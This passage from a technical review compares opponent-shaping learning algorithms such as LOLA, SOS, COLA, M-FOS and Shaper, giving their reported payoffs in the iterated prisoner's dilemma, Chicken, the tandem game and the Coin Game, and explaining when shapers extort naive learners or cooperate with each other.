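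Two later experiments are consistent with this reading. Lu and colleagues reran the match and got -1.30 for LOLA and -1.52 for the naive learner. They report that, of the methods they tested, only their own M-FOS scored above mutual cooperation against at least one opponent. Lee and colleagues used a version of LOLA that infers the partner's strategy from its moves. On their payoff scale, LOLA averaged 2.90 a round and the naive learner 2.60, over 50 matches of 20 rounds. Both scores are well above the 1 for mutual defection and below the 3 for mutual cooperation.

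The small model predicted more extreme outcomes for most moderate values of η, either a fair split or an agent that scores above -1. One likely reason is the way the agents store their strategies. In the work of Lu and colleagues and Zhao and colleagues, agents adjust unrestricted numbers, which a sigmoid function converts into probabilities between 0 and 1. A step in such a number moves q by an amount proportional to q(1 - q). The partner's step enters both factors of the shaping term, so the term is multiplied by [q(1 - q)]², which is 1/16 when q = 0.5 and only about 0.002 when q = 0.95. The own-payoff term has no matching factor. Shaping is therefore strongest when the partner cooperates about half the time and fades as it cooperates more. The own-payoff term then takes over, and the agent begins to defect more. Foerster and colleagues did not test this explanation, and their averages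 are too coarse to confirm it.

### Does it pay to switch to LOLA?

Foerster and colleagues also treat their table as a game in which each player chooses a learning rule instead of a move. Switching from naive learning to LOLA raises a player's payoff from -1.99 to -1.28 if the partner is naive, and from -1.54 to -1.04 if the partner uses LOLA. LOLA is the better choice in both cases, so they call it dominant over naive learning.

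The choice between rules is not another prisoner's dilemma. When one player switches, the other benefits as well.

The second-order agent tested whether anticipating a LOLA agent helps even more than anticipating a naive learner, which could lead to an arms race. It did worse than ordinary LOLA against both partners, scoring -1.46 instead of -1.28 against a naive learner and -1.17 instead of -1.04 against LOLA. The first result isn't very surprising, since the agent's assumption about its partner was false. The second is more informative, because the assumption was correct and the extra foresight still lowered both players' payoffs.

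Foerster and colleagues concluded that a pair of LOLA agents may be in equilibrium among learning rules that follow local gradients, but said that an opponent searching more widely might exploit LOLA. M-FOS later exploited it. The dominance argument therefore covers only the rules in the table.

They also entered LOLA in a round-robin tournament against four older algorithms. Two were Q-learners, one of which kept estimates for combinations of both players' actions. The third, policy hill-climbing, gradually shifts its probabilities towards the action that looks best, and the fourth, "Win or Learn Fast", does the same but learns faster when it is losing. Each pair played 1,000 episodes of 200 rounds. LOLA had the highest average return in the prisoner's dilemma but ranked in the middle in matching pennies, where one player's gain is always the other's loss. An agent can come first in such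 a tournament without exploiting anyone. Lee and colleagues note that tit-for-tat won Axelrod's tournaments without outscoring a single opponent.

In their own 2026 tournament, LOLA did less well against other shapers. The version that infers its partner's strategy came second of nine methods in the prisoner's dilemma, helped by a score of 2.90 against the naive learner. Against M-FOS and four other shaping methods, it averaged between 1.31 and 1.77 a round, closer to the payoff for mutual defection than to that for mutual cooperation. In self-play it reached 0.43 on a scale where the worst entrant scored 0 and the best 1, while naive learners reached 0.03. LOLA's near-perfect cooperation in the original experiments depended on having a partner that used the same method and on knowing that partner exactly.

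### The same strategy stored differently

The own-payoff and shaping terms are both gradients with respect to parameters, so LOLA's result depends on an agent's parameters and can differ between agents that behave identically in every situation. Zhao and colleagues built two neural networks with the same design and behaviour but different weights. After one LOLA update each, the networks behaved very differently from each other.

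They went on to measure how much this matters for cooperation. Their game has the same payoffs as the one that Foerster and colleagues used, apart from a change of scale. These are the average probabilities of cooperating that LOLA agents learned over 20 runs, with the learning rates that worked best:

| After this round (own move first) | Table of probabilities | Neural network | Transformed table |
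|---|---|---|---|
| First move | 1.00 | 0.15 | 0.00 |
| Both cooperated | 1.00 | 0.41 | 0.00 |
| Cooperated, partner defected | 0.00 | 0.06 | 0.96 |
| Defected, partner cooperated | 1.00 | 0.35 | 0.00 |
| Both defected | 0.00 | 0.03 | 0.00 |

The agents in the first column have learned tit-for-tat exactly, and those in the second mostly defect. For the third, Zhao and colleagues rewrote the table so that changing one number also shifted the probabilities in the other situations. The agents could still express all the same strategies, including tit-for-tat, but none learned it. They learned to defect almost everywhere, except after being the only one to cooperate.

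Zhao and colleagues propose a remedy called proximal LOLA, or POLA. The agent looks for the strategy that does best after subtracting a penalty for changes in its behaviour, instead of taking a fixed-size step in its parameters. In its ideal form, POLA gives the same result however the agent stores its strategy. Neural-network agents trained with a practical approximation also learned to reciprocate, cooperating with probability 0.99 after mutual cooperation and 0.02 after mutual defection. They were more forgiving than tit-for-tat, cooperating with probability 0.45 after only their partner had defected.

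This finding limits what the worked gradient can explain. Its directions are right for an agent that adjusts each of its probabilities separately. If one parameter affects several probabilities, an update that rewards cooperation in one situation can change behaviour in another, and the agent may never learn to cooperate much more after its partner cooperates than after it defects, which is the response that teaches the partner to cooperate.

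### The Coin Game

Foerster and colleagues also tested whether LOLA works when a strategy takes more than five numbers to describe. They used the Coin Game, which Adam Lerer and Alexander Peysakhovich had devised as a larger version of the prisoner's dilemma. A red agent and a blue agent move around a small grid on which red and blue coins appear one at a time. An agent gets 1 point for picking up any coin, but if the coin has the other agent's colour, the other agent loses 2. An agent cooperates by taking only coins of its own colour and defects by taking every coin it can. If both agents defect, they average zero points.

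The agents were recurrent neural networks, which can remember earlier moves, and they estimated all their gradients from sampled games. Over 10 training runs, naive learners picked up coins regardless of colour. With LOLA, about 80% of the coins that agents picked up were their own colour. When the LOLA agents had to infer each other's strategies from observed moves, the figure was about 60%. The pair gains 1 point when an agent takes a coin of its own colour and loses 1 point when it takes one of the other colour. Perfect cooperation would therefore earn the pair 1 point per coin, while the LOLA agents averaged about 0.6, and two thirds less, about 0.2, when they had to infer each other's strategies.

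The Coin Game results have not held up as well as those from the prisoner's dilemma. Zhao and colleagues found errors in the original program, one of which gave the red agent every coin that both agents reached at the same time, and they say these errors make the published results impossible to reproduce. In their corrected version, LOLA agents quickly learned to take every coin, and their later training was very unstable. POLA agents learned to leave each other's coins alone. The comparison with the original isn't exact, because Zhao and colleagues used a newer way of estimating LOLA's gradient, a different network and shorter games. But they tried a range of learning rates and found none that made LOLA cooperate reliably. Lu and colleagues left LOLA out of their Coin Game experiments because earlier work had found that it made no significant progress even in a simplified version where the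 agents shared all rewards.

The difficulty comes partly from the shaping term, which contains a second derivative that is much noisier to estimate from samples than a first derivative. OpenAI acknowledged in 2017 that LOLA needed large batches of complete games to reduce this noise, which took a lot of memory and computation. The cross-derivative also has an entry for every pair of parameters, one from each agent. *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* (2025) describes LOLA's complexity as quadratic in the number of parameters, which makes it impractical for language models.

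## LOLA in Chicken and the tandem game: two shapers that harm each other

LOLA's shaping term strengthens any behaviour that makes the partner learn something useful to the agent. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma this leads to reciprocity, because a partner that faces reciprocity learns to cooperate. In some other games the behaviour the term strengthens is refusing to give way, and two LOLA agents can then do worse than two naive learners.

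### The tandem game

Letcher, Foerster and colleagues (2018), in *Stable Opponent Shaping in Differentiable Games*, built a small game to show this. Two riders sit on a tandem, facing opposite directions. The first pedals with force x and the second with force y, and a negative number means pedalling backwards. Each rider tries to make its own loss as small as possible:

L1 = (x + y)² - 2x

L2 = (x + y)² - 2y

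The squared part is a penalty on both riders when their efforts don't cancel out. The other part is each rider's private benefit from pedalling forwards.

The first rider's loss changes with x at a rate of 2(x + y) - 2, and the second rider's loss changes with y at the same rate. Both rates are zero when x + y = 1, so two naive learners settle somewhere on that line. Their losses there are 1 - 2x and 2x - 1, which sum to zero. This is already more pedalling than is best for the pair, whose total loss is lowest at x + y = 1/2, where the riders' losses average -0.25.

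LOLA agents pedal harder still. If the first rider raises x by one unit, a naive partner with learning rate α will take a next step that is lower by 2α. Each unit by which the partner eases off saves the first rider 2(x + y). Multiplying the two gives a shaping term of 4α(x + y), which pushes x upward. On the line x + y = 1, where a naive learner would stop, this push is the only force left, so the LOLA rider keeps going. The other rider does the same, and they come to rest only at

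x + y = (1 - 2α)/(1 - 4α)

With α = 0.1, the sum is 4/3 and the average loss is 4/9. Letcher and colleagues ran LOLA pairs 300 times and found the same average loss. If α is 1/4 or more, the pair never converges.

Letcher and colleagues call this behaviour "arrogant". Each agent accelerates on the assumption that the other will comply, and both suffer because neither does.

The assumption is correct when the partner is naive. When a LOLA rider and a naive rider both learn at a rate of 0.1, the sum x + y settles at 1.125. Every later update still raises x by 0.025 and lowers y by 0.025, so the LOLA rider's loss falls by 0.05 each time and the naive rider's rises by 0.05.

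### LookAhead and Stable Opponent Shaping

Letcher and colleagues' version of LOLA includes a term for how the partner's predicted step changes the value of the agent's own choices, which the original left out.

Zhang and Lesser published an older method in 2010, which Letcher and colleagues named LookAhead. It also keeps this term but drops the shaping term. A LookAhead agent predicts its partner's next step but assumes it cannot influence that step. On the line x + y = 1 the predicted step is zero, so two LookAhead riders stay where they are. Letcher and colleagues proved that, with small enough steps and under a technical condition, LookAhead converges to nearby stable points in every game with smooth losses.

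But LookAhead agents mostly defect in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. The small model from earlier shows why. If the partner cooperates at a rate q and the agent predicts a change of Δq, the agent's gradient is -(q + Δq) for a and -(1 - q - Δq) for b. These are the naive learner's gradients with q replaced by the predicted q + Δq. Both are negative, so the agent learns to cooperate less whatever its partner did last.

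Stable Opponent Shaping, or SOS, adds the shaping term to LookAhead with a weight p between 0 and 1. At p = 0 the agent is a LookAhead agent and at p = 1 it is a LOLA agent. Two rules set p at every step:

- The combined step must point in broadly the same direction as the LookAhead step. If the shaping term pulls too hard the other way, p falls until this holds.
- Where the naive gradients are nearly zero, p shrinks with their square, so shaping fades out close to a resting point.

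In Letcher and colleagues' experiments, SOS pairs averaged a loss of 0 in the tandem game. In the prisoner's dilemma, they mostly learned tit-for-tat, and their losses were almost identical to LOLA's. The fading rule could leave agents stuck in mutual defection, which is also a resting point, so Letcher and colleagues made the rule apply only very close to such points.

SOS protects a pair only if both agents use it. In *Learning in two-player games between transparent opponents*, Hutter (2021) paired a LOLA agent with an SOS agent in the tandem game, and the LOLA agent exploited the SOS agent. Two SOS agents do better than two LOLA agents, but each player does better by choosing LOLA whatever the other chooses, so the choice of algorithm is itself a prisoner's dilemma. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, by contrast, a player who switched from naive learning to LOLA raised both players'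 payoffs.

### Chicken

In Chicken, two drivers head towards each other and each can swerve or go straight. Lu and colleagues used these payoffs:

| | Partner swerves | Partner goes straight |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent swerves** | 0, 0 | -1, +1 |
| **Agent goes straight** | +1, -1 | -100, -100 |

Unlike a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, Chicken has no move that is always best. A driver does best to swerve if the other goes straight, and to go straight if the other swerves. The game has two equilibria in which one driver swerves and the other doesn't, and each driver prefers the one where the other swerves.

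Lu and colleagues started agents from random strategies and let them learn for 100 updates. These are LOLA's average scores:

| LOLA's partner | LOLA | Partner |
|---|---|---|
| Naive learner | 0.94 | -0.97 |
| M-FOS | 0.87 | -0.94 |
| M-FOS, choosing its own starting strategy | -1.5 | 0.5 |
| LOLA | -85.96 | -85.96 |

A pair of naive learners averaged 0. Against a naive learner, LOLA earned more than 0, the payoff when both players swerve, and its partner earned less. LOLA therefore exploited the naive learner, which it did not do in the prisoner's dilemma.

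The scores also show how often the drivers crashed, because the two payoffs add up to 0 unless the drivers crash, when they add up to -200. By this calculation, a LOLA agent and a naive learner almost never crashed, while two LOLA agents crashed in about 86% of rounds.

According to Lu and colleagues, a single update makes LOLA go straight with high probability against most random strategies. A one-round calculation shows how this can happen. Suppose both drivers go straight with probability 1/2, store this probability as log-odds (which can take any value), and have learning rates of 1. The own-payoff term of the update is -12.25, because going straight is dangerous against a partner who may do the same. The shaping term is +79.7, because going straight more often gives the partner a strong reason to swerve. The terms add up to about +67, so the agent becomes virtually certain to go straight.

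A naive partner has only the -12.25 term, so it swerves. A LOLA partner also becomes nearly certain to go straight, and the two crash. They keep crashing because, when both are nearly certain, a change in log-odds hardly changes their behaviour, and both terms shrink almost to zero.

The results with M-FOS, a shaper that plans over many of its partner's updates, suggest that the agent that commits first has the advantage. M-FOS normally started from a random strategy, and by the time it could respond, LOLA was already going straight. When M-FOS could also choose its starting strategy, it did better than LOLA.

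### Drivers who can predict each other

Hutter studied Chicken between agents that can predict how the other will act against them and respond to the prediction. To prevent an endless regress, each agent has to act without a prediction at least 0.1% of the time. Each agent gets 30 points if both swerve and loses 30 if they crash. If only one swerves, that agent gets 0 and the other gets 40.

This transparency helped in the prisoner's dilemma. LOLA agents almost always ended up cooperating, even in a single round, when they assumed their partner's learning rate was about three times its real value. In Chicken it helped much less. When the assumed rate was low, one driver always went straight and the other always swerved, as happened with naive learners. At middling rates, mutual swerving became the most common outcome for LOLA pairs, but SOS pairs never improved significantly on naive pairs.

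Drivers could also outmanoeuvre each other. A LOLA agent that assumed a rate of 3 averaged 33.0 to 9.8 against one that assumed 1, and 39.4 to 1.0 against one that assumed 10. Two agents that both assumed a rate of 3 averaged only 21.2, barely more than the 20 that a pair averages when one driver always swerves for the other. In one pairing, an SOS agent won by learning to ignore its predictions and always go straight.

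These results come from the exact version of LOLA. With the original first-order version, which uses a straight-line approximation, LOLA and SOS pairs both crashed when the assumed rate was high. The one-round calculation above shows how this approximation can make an agent greatly overestimate what it can gain by pushing. The predicted step of -12.25 would lower the partner's probability of going straight by about 3 if the slope stayed constant, but a probability of 1/2 can't fall by more than 1/2.

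The safeguard in SOS failed because it compares each step with LookAhead's. When both drivers are going straight, the naive gradient points towards swerving, but LookAhead's step may not, because it accounts for the other driver's predicted swerve.

### Is the wrong model of the partner to blame?

Letcher and colleagues suspected that LOLA agents were arrogant because each wrongly assumes the other is naive. If so, agents that model each other correctly should stop overshooting.

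Willi, Letcher and colleagues (2022), in *COLA*, tested this idea. They call a pair of update rules f1 and f2 consistent if each is the right shaping step given the step that the other will actually take:

f1 = -α · (gradient of L1(θ1, θ2 + f2) with respect to θ1)

f2 = -α · (gradient of L2(θ1 + f1, θ2) with respect to θ2)

Continuing from second-order LOLA to third order, fourth order and so on may not converge to such a pair. In the tandem game with α = 1, the predicted steps roughly double with every order. COLA instead trains neural networks to output steps that satisfy both equations.

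The harm shrank but did not disappear. For α = 0.1, formulas from the three papers give these resting points on the tandem:

| Pair | x + y | Average loss |
|---|---|---|
| Best for both together | 0.50 | -0.25 |
| Naive, LookAhead or SOS | 1.00 | 0 |
| Consistent shapers | 1.17 | 0.20 |
| LOLA, exact | 1.31 | 0.41 |
| LOLA, first-order | 1.33 | 0.44 |

The row for consistent shapers uses the simplest solution that converges, in which each step is a linear function of x and y. A LOLA agent expects its partner to ease off by 0.20 for every unit that it pushes, while a consistent agent correctly expects 0.146. That figure is still above zero, so pushing still looks worthwhile. Willi and colleagues proved that no linear consistent pair can stay at more than one of the tandem's stable points, for any α. They conclude that shaping remains arrogant even between consistent agents.

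Consistency did have other benefits. COLA pairs converged in the tandem game at high values of α, where LOLA and SOS pairs did not. In the prisoner's dilemma at high α, COLA pairs learned a noisy form of tit-for-tat and came close to the best total payoff.

In Chicken, with the payoffs that Lu and colleagues used, COLA pairs swerved at high look-ahead rates, while first-order LOLA and SOS pairs crashed. Exact LOLA pairs also swerved, even though they still modelled each other as naive. A wrong model of the partner is therefore not enough to cause the crash, and in these runs the first-order approximation made the difference. However, Lu and colleagues give the exact formula for LOLA in their paper and still report crashes. Their program may have used the first-order version, or other differences in the set-up may matter.

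### When giving way helps both

In all three games, a LOLA agent pressures its partner to give way, but the kind of pressure that works differs. In the prisoner's dilemma, the agent has to offer something in return, as tit-for-tat does by cooperating with a partner that cooperates. Two agents can both do this without losing anything, because neither has to carry out its threat to defect, and both gain when both give way.

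In the tandem game and in a single round of Chicken, an agent applies pressure by taking the harmful action itself. A driver gets the other to swerve by going straight, and the one who swerves gets nothing in return. One driver's gain is the other's loss, as it is for riders moving along the line x + y = 1. Both agents would still benefit if they both gave way, but the shaping term pushes each of them to give way less.

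Repeating the game should allow conditional pressure in Chicken as well, since a driver can then swerve for partners who swerved last time. Hutter found more mutual swerving in a repeated version, over a wide range of assumed learning rates. But repetition doesn't guarantee mutual swerving. A later revision of *Opponent Aware Reinforcement Learning* (Gallego, Naveiro and colleagues, 2019) tests agents in repeated Chicken against LOQA, a newer shaper that models its partner as a Q-learner. LOQA went straight until simpler learners gave way. When it met an agent that also expected its opponent to give way, both ended up always going straight and got -4 a round. An agent that weighed several possible models of its opponent learned that LOQA would not yield, and swerved. It avoided the crash but got -2, while LOQA got 1.

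Lee and colleagues also used repeated Chicken, with a milder crash that pays 0 when mutual swerving pays 3. In self-play, naive learners scored 0.85 on a 0-to-1 scale and LOLA agents only 0.52, whereas LOLA had been far ahead on the same scale in the prisoner's dilemma. M-FOS (0.07) and a related shaper called SHAPER (0) did worst. Lee and colleagues suggest that these two had learned mainly to exploit because they trained only against naive learners. A version of Lee and colleagues' own method that trained only against copies of itself did learn mutual swerving, but its training rewarded each copy with the pair's average payoff, which removes the incentive to make the other driver swerve.

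## M-FOS: earning more than mutual cooperation from a naive learner

LOLA predicts one of its partner's learning steps and changes its own strategy a little at a time. Model-Free Opponent Shaping (M-FOS) plans across 100 of its partner's learning steps and can replace its whole strategy after each one. The longer planning horizon and the freedom to change strategy let it earn more from a naive learner than it would have earned from mutual cooperation.

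### A game in which each move is a strategy

Lu and colleagues train M-FOS in an outer game, where a single move is the choice of a strategy for a complete repeated prisoner's dilemma. The outer game runs like this:

1. Both agents start with random memory-one strategies.
2. They play one full episode of the repeated game, and each receives its payoff.
3. The partner updates its strategy with its own learning rule. At the same time, M-FOS looks at the two strategies from the last episode and picks its strategy for the next one.
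4. Steps 2 and 3 repeat until the partner has made 100 updates.

M-FOS tries to maximise its total payoff over all these episodes. A small neural network picks its strategies. Lu and colleagues train the network by trial and error, playing the outer game many times and keeping the changes that raise the total. The method is "model-free" because the network isn't given a formula for how the partner learns and, unlike LOLA, the method doesn't differentiate through the partner's updates. M-FOS does, however, see its partner's exact strategy after every episode.

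LOLA's update adds a term for its own payoff to a term for shaping its partner's learning, so a single, slowly changing strategy has to teach the partner and earn reward from it at the same time. M-FOS can teach the partner and earn reward from it at different times.

### Building cooperation, then taking from it

Against a naive learner, M-FOS averaged -0.51 and the learner averaged -2.14. Solving the payoff formulas for p and q shows that the learner cooperated in about 95% of rounds and M-FOS in about 40%. Two other groups have rerun the match. Lee and colleagues got about -0.475 for M-FOS and -2.175 for the learner. Cooijmans, Aghajohari and Courville (2023), in *Meta-Value Learning*, trained 30 M-FOS agents with the original code and got -0.56 and -2.02.

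Planning far ahead isn't enough by itself to do better than mutual cooperation. Lu and colleagues also tested M-MAML, which takes the same 100 updates into account but chooses only its starting strategy and then learns naively. It earned -1.25 and its naive partner earned -1.28, nearly equal payoffs that were both below the payoff for mutual cooperation.

Lu and colleagues plotted M-FOS's strategies over one run. M-FOS first played tit-for-tat until the learner was cooperating most of the time. Then it alternated between an extortion-like strategy and plain defection, and the learner's strategy swung back and forth in response.

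The learner's score is surprising, because an agent that always defects gets either -2 or 0 in every round and so can't average less than -2. The small model from earlier shows how a learner can end up below that. Suppose the partner starts at q = 0.5 and takes steps of size 0.25. These are the average payoffs over 100 episodes for some plans that the agent could follow:

| Agent's plan | Agent | Partner |
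|---|---|---|
| Always defect | -1.99 | -2.01 |
| Always play tit-for-tat | -1.01 | -1.01 |
| Always extort with (3/5, 0) | -0.64 | -1.81 |
| Tit-for-tat for two episodes, then (1/2, 0) | -0.52 | -1.99 |
| Tit-for-tat for two episodes, then alternate defection and tit-for-tat | -0.64 | -2.11 |

The last two plans both begin by building cooperation. Tit-for-tat does this fastest, and once the partner cooperates fully, the agent can keep it fully cooperative by playing (1/2, 0).

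Alternating between defection and tit-for-tat pushes the partner's score clearly below -2 because each of its updates responds to a strategy that the agent has already dropped. The partner cooperates less after an episode of defection, just as the agent returns to tit-for-tat, and cooperates fully again after an episode of tit-for-tat, just as the agent defects. Lu and colleagues similarly explain that their result occurs because the naive learner's update doesn't reach the best response in a single step.

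The naive learners in these experiments learn even more slowly when they cooperate a lot, because they store probabilities as log-odds. We can repeat the calculation for a partner that stores q this way and learns at the rate Lu and colleagues used. The agent defects whenever q is at least 0.9 and plays tit-for-tat otherwise. One episode of tit-for-tat raises q from 0.5 to 0.998. The agent can then defect for 23 episodes before q falls below 0.9, and one more episode of tit-for-tat brings it back above 0.99. Over 100 episodes, the agent averages about -0.1 and the partner about -2.9. M-FOS exploited its partner much less than this, but its partner had five probabilities to adjust instead of one, and M-FOS had to find its pattern by trial and error.

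The exploitation also depends on what M-FOS is rewarded for. The Cooperative AI Foundation's article *The Sweeping Powers of Model-Free Opponent Shaping* describes a version that maximised the average of both players' rewards and led every partner in the tests to full mutual cooperation.

### A partner that responds at once

To test M-FOS without the delay, Lu and colleagues gave it a partner that sees M-FOS's next strategy and takes a thousand gradient steps before playing. M-FOS still averaged -0.71, the same amount that an extortioner with a factor of 3 earns in the undiscounted model. When they plotted the payoffs that different partners could get against M-FOS's strategy, the points lay close to a straight line that favoured M-FOS, as in Press and Dyson's extortion relation.

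M-FOS rediscovered extortion without being given that result, and *AI Finds A Way* reports that this surprised the researchers. The two discoveries came only about a decade apart, so a machine could have found extortion first in slightly different circumstances.

In theory, M-FOS could have earned more, up to about -0.5. It may have left a margin because it draws each strategy at random from a range around its target. This naive learner immediately stops cooperating if the slope a - b falls below about 1/2, so an extortioner whose strategies vary randomly does better by aiming somewhat above that threshold.

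Matching pennies is the opposite case, where only the delay can help. One player wins if the two coins match and the other wins if they don't, so there is no joint gain for an extortioner to divide. M-FOS still won 0.20 a round from a naive learner by repeatedly drawing it towards one side and then switching. LOLA scored close to zero against the same learner.

### Two M-FOS agents

Two M-FOS agents that train against each other from scratch have the same problem as two naive learners. Each improves its way of choosing strategies while treating the other's as fixed. Lu and colleagues describe such training as unstable and highly dependent on where it starts.

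They therefore have each M-FOS agent play only against naive learners at first. The probability of meeting a naive learner then falls gradually to zero, so the two M-FOS agents play each other more and more. Lee and colleagues report that in the released code, the probability drops by 0.0015 with each training update and reaches zero at update 667 of 1,024.

With this schedule, M-FOS agents earned -1.01 each, and most of their final strategies were close to tit-for-tat. They could have extorted each other or settled into mutual defection, and nothing in their reward favoured the partner.

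Lee and colleagues' results suggest that the schedule matters a lot. On their 0-to-1 scale for self-play, M-FOS agents trained only against naive learners scored 0.005, less than a pair of naive learners. Agents trained with the schedule were not in the tournament, but they earned 2.988 a round in a game where mutual cooperation yields 3, which would have scored 1.028 on the same scale. The comparison isn't quite even, because the agents trained with the schedule had trained together, while the others played copies of themselves. It also doesn't show whether an M-FOS agent would cooperate with one from a different training run.

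Meulemans and colleagues later explained why experience with naive learners helps: it turns both agents into extortioners, and an extortioner's partner gains by cooperating.

The scores of -0.51 and -1.01 come from separately trained networks. Lu and colleagues trained one M-FOS agent against naive learners and others with the self-play schedule. Their results show that agents trained with the same method can learn to exploit naive learners or to cooperate with each other, but they don't show a single agent working out which kind of partner it has met and adapting to it.

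### Exploiting LOLA

The best-known M-FOS scores combine two training methods. One is PPO (proximal policy optimisation), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm that changes a network in small steps. The other is a genetic algorithm, which makes large random changes to many copies of a network and keeps the best. Lu and colleagues report whichever did better against each partner in their main table, and give both sets of results in an appendix. The first number in each cell is M-FOS's payoff:

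| Partner | M-FOS trained with PPO | M-FOS trained with a genetic algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Naive learner | -0.51, -2.14 | -0.75, -1.69 |
| LOLA | -1.03, -1.02 | -0.73, -2.09 |
| M-MAML | -0.84, -1.52 | -0.67, -1.86 |

M-FOS trained with the genetic algorithm exploited LOLA almost as severely as the PPO version exploited a naive learner. LOLA cooperated in about 82% of rounds and M-FOS in about 36%, and LOLA would have done better by always defecting. LOLA always follows the same formula, which makes it as predictable as a naive learner, so an agent that can anticipate many of its updates can steer it in the same way. Being a shaper therefore doesn't protect an agent from a shaper with more foresight, and according to the Cooperative AI Foundation article, more advanced methods could one day exploit M-FOS too.

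With PPO, M-FOS and LOLA cooperated. The difference between the two training methods fits Foerster and colleagues' suspicion that exploiting LOLA takes a wider search than local gradients allow. When Cooijmans and colleagues reran this match, the agents also cooperated, each scoring -1.02. So greater foresight makes it possible to exploit LOLA, but training may never find a strategy that does.

### The Coin Game

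In the Coin Game, M-FOS no longer sees its partner's strategy and has to judge it from the moves on the grid. One recurrent network plays the game, and a second one watches each episode and sends the first a signal that adjusts its behaviour in the next. The partner is a naive learner trained with PPO. These are the total scores over 16 episodes:

| Pair | First agent | Second agent |
|---|---|---|
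| M-FOS and PPO learner | 44.26 | -24.62 |
| Two M-FOS agents | 20.56 | 20.56 |
| Two PPO learners | 4.25 | 4.25 |

M-FOS earned more than twice as much from the naive learner as from another M-FOS agent. The learner earned far less than it would have against another naive learner, although the two agents together earned more than a pair of naive learners. Lu and colleagues found that the learner picked up more coins of its own colour as the episodes went on, which means M-FOS was teaching it to cooperate.

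Lee and colleagues found even stronger exploitation when they ran the original code, with M-FOS averaging 70.89 and the learner averaging -75.00. Cooperation was less reliable, as only one of their three self-play runs reached their pass mark of 15.4. The other two scored 14.44 and 8.74.

A learner can score low in the Coin Game without being shaped. In *Scaling Opponent Shaping to High Dimensional Games*, Khan, Willi and colleagues (2024) found that an experienced agent can grab the coins before a beginner reaches them, so the beginner never learns to play. They reduced this problem by showing each agent the grid from its own position. They also found that an agent without memory could shape its partner about as well as one with it, because the positions of players and coins often reveal who has just defected. The Coin Game is therefore a weaker test of long-term shaping than it seems.

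### Meta-Value Learning

M-FOS can jump from any strategy to any other, and Cooijmans and colleagues argue that it uses these jumps to derail slower learners. Their own method, Meta-Value Learning (MeVa), has to change its strategy gradually. It trains a network to predict the long-run payoff of any pair of strategies, accounting for both agents' future learning. It then steps in the direction that raises this prediction fastest.

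MeVa exploited naive learners nearly as well as M-FOS did, earning -0.55 while its partner got -2.00. Cooijmans and colleagues' plots show MeVa adopting an extortion strategy almost immediately, then making it more extreme until the partner gained almost nothing by cooperating. In the small model, building cooperation and then holding the partner with (1/2, 0) gave similar scores of -0.52 and -1.99. Exploitation therefore does not require abrupt changes, though they may explain how M-FOS pushed the learner below -2.

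Two MeVa agents cooperated, earning -1.05 each. They trained together from the beginning and shared a prediction network, so they didn't need a period of playing against naive learners. But when Cooijmans and colleagues fixed how much weight the agents gave to the future, instead of varying it during training, the agents learned to defect.

Against LOLA, MeVa earned -1.15 and LOLA -1.03. MeVa looks much further ahead than LOLA, yet it came off slightly worse.

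### Shaper

Khan and colleagues simplified M-FOS into a method that they call Shaper. A single recurrent network plays the game and keeps its memory from one episode to the next, so it can respond both to the partner's last moves and to how the partner has been changing. Khan and colleagues compared it with M-FOS and with the Good Shepherd, an older method that learns one strategy and keeps it while the partner learns. Their prisoner's dilemma has a fixed number of rounds, and each shaper played a naive learner trained with PPO:

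| Shaper's method | Shaper | Naive learner |
|---|---|---|
| Shaper | -0.1 | -2.8 |
| M-FOS | -0.6 | -2.3 |
| Good Shepherd | -1.0 | -1.3 |

These scores mean that Shaper cooperated in only about a tenth of rounds, while the learner almost always cooperated and scored much lower than it would have by always defecting. The scores are close to the -0.1 and -2.9 in the log-odds calculation. PPO differs from the learning rule used there, but a PPO learner may keep cooperating for a similar reason, since it rarely tries defection and so gets little evidence that defecting would raise its score.

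Khan and colleagues also tested what happens if the partner stops learning after two episodes. Shaper detected the change and switched to defecting, which is the best response once it can no longer influence what the partner learns. It earned -0.8 and the partner -2.0. When the researchers erased Shaper's memory between episodes, it kept to its old strategy and earned only -1.25, while the partner earned -1.75.

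In the Coin Game, Shaper earned 4.63 an episode and the learner -3.35. The preprint *Scaling Opponent Shaping to High Dimensional Games* (2023) reports that the learner did worse when trials continued for 5,000 episodes. By then, Shaper was earning 5.21 and the learner -4.84.

The pattern broke down in a larger grid game called "IPD in the Matrix". Players collect "cooperate" and "defect" coins, and when two players interact, the mix of coins that each one holds determines how likely it is to cooperate. Khan and colleagues report these scores per episode:

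| Pair | First agent | Second agent |
|---|---|---|
| Shaper and naive learner | 22.44 | 21.49 |
| M-FOS and naive learner | 15.49 | 23.88 |
| Two naive learners | 5.56 | 5.56 |

Both shapers made their partners much better off, and M-FOS earned less than the learner it was shaping. Shaper helped its partner mainly by picking up most of the coins early on, especially the "defect" coins, which left the learner with mostly "cooperate" coins to collect. The learner then found that holding these coins increased its reward. A shaper that maximises only its own payoff can therefore leave a naive learner with nearly equal gains if the game lets it encourage cooperation without exploiting its partner.

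Khan and colleagues then had the shapers play each other, although they had trained only against naive learners. Two Shaper agents earned 16.48 each and two M-FOS agents 16.25 each, about three times as much as two naive learners. But when a Shaper agent played an M-FOS agent, Shaper earned only 7.32 and M-FOS 5.08. Lee and colleagues found that the two methods also did badly against each other in the ordinary repeated prisoner's dilemma, where Shaper averaged 1.35 and M-FOS 1.42, while mutual defection gives each player 1.

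## COALA-PG: how extortion turns into cooperation between two shapers

M-FOS agents learned to cooperate with each other after practising on naive learners, even though that practice teaches them to extort. Meulemans and colleagues used simple strategies and exact gradients to work out how extortion leads to cooperation. They then built a learning rule, COALA-PG ("co-agent learning-aware policy gradients"), to get the same results with neural networks.

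### What a shaper's gradient contains

In the exact version, all agents play memory-one strategies in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. A shaper keeps its strategy fixed while a naive partner, which starts from a random strategy, takes a series of learning steps. The shaper then adjusts its strategy to raise its total payoff over the series. Its gradient therefore includes the effect of its strategy on each of the partner's learning steps.

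When two shapers play each other, neither changes its strategy during the series, so neither sees the other learn. The average payoff over the series is therefore the same as for a single game, and each shaper's gradient reduces to the own-payoff term. Two shapers then improve against each other exactly as two naive learners would, and whether they cooperate depends on their initial strategies.

### Learning to extort from a standing start

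Meulemans and colleagues first trained shapers against naive learners only. Even shapers that began by defecting in every round learned to extort them.

A shaper can escape from pure defection because its random partners sometimes cooperate, which gives it something to reward. At pure defection, the gradient raises only one of the shaper's five cooperation probabilities, the one that applies after it defected and its partner cooperated. Two of the others apply only after the shaper itself has cooperated, so a shaper that always defects never uses them. Cooperating on the first move would lower its payoff, and cooperating after mutual defection would reward a partner for defecting.

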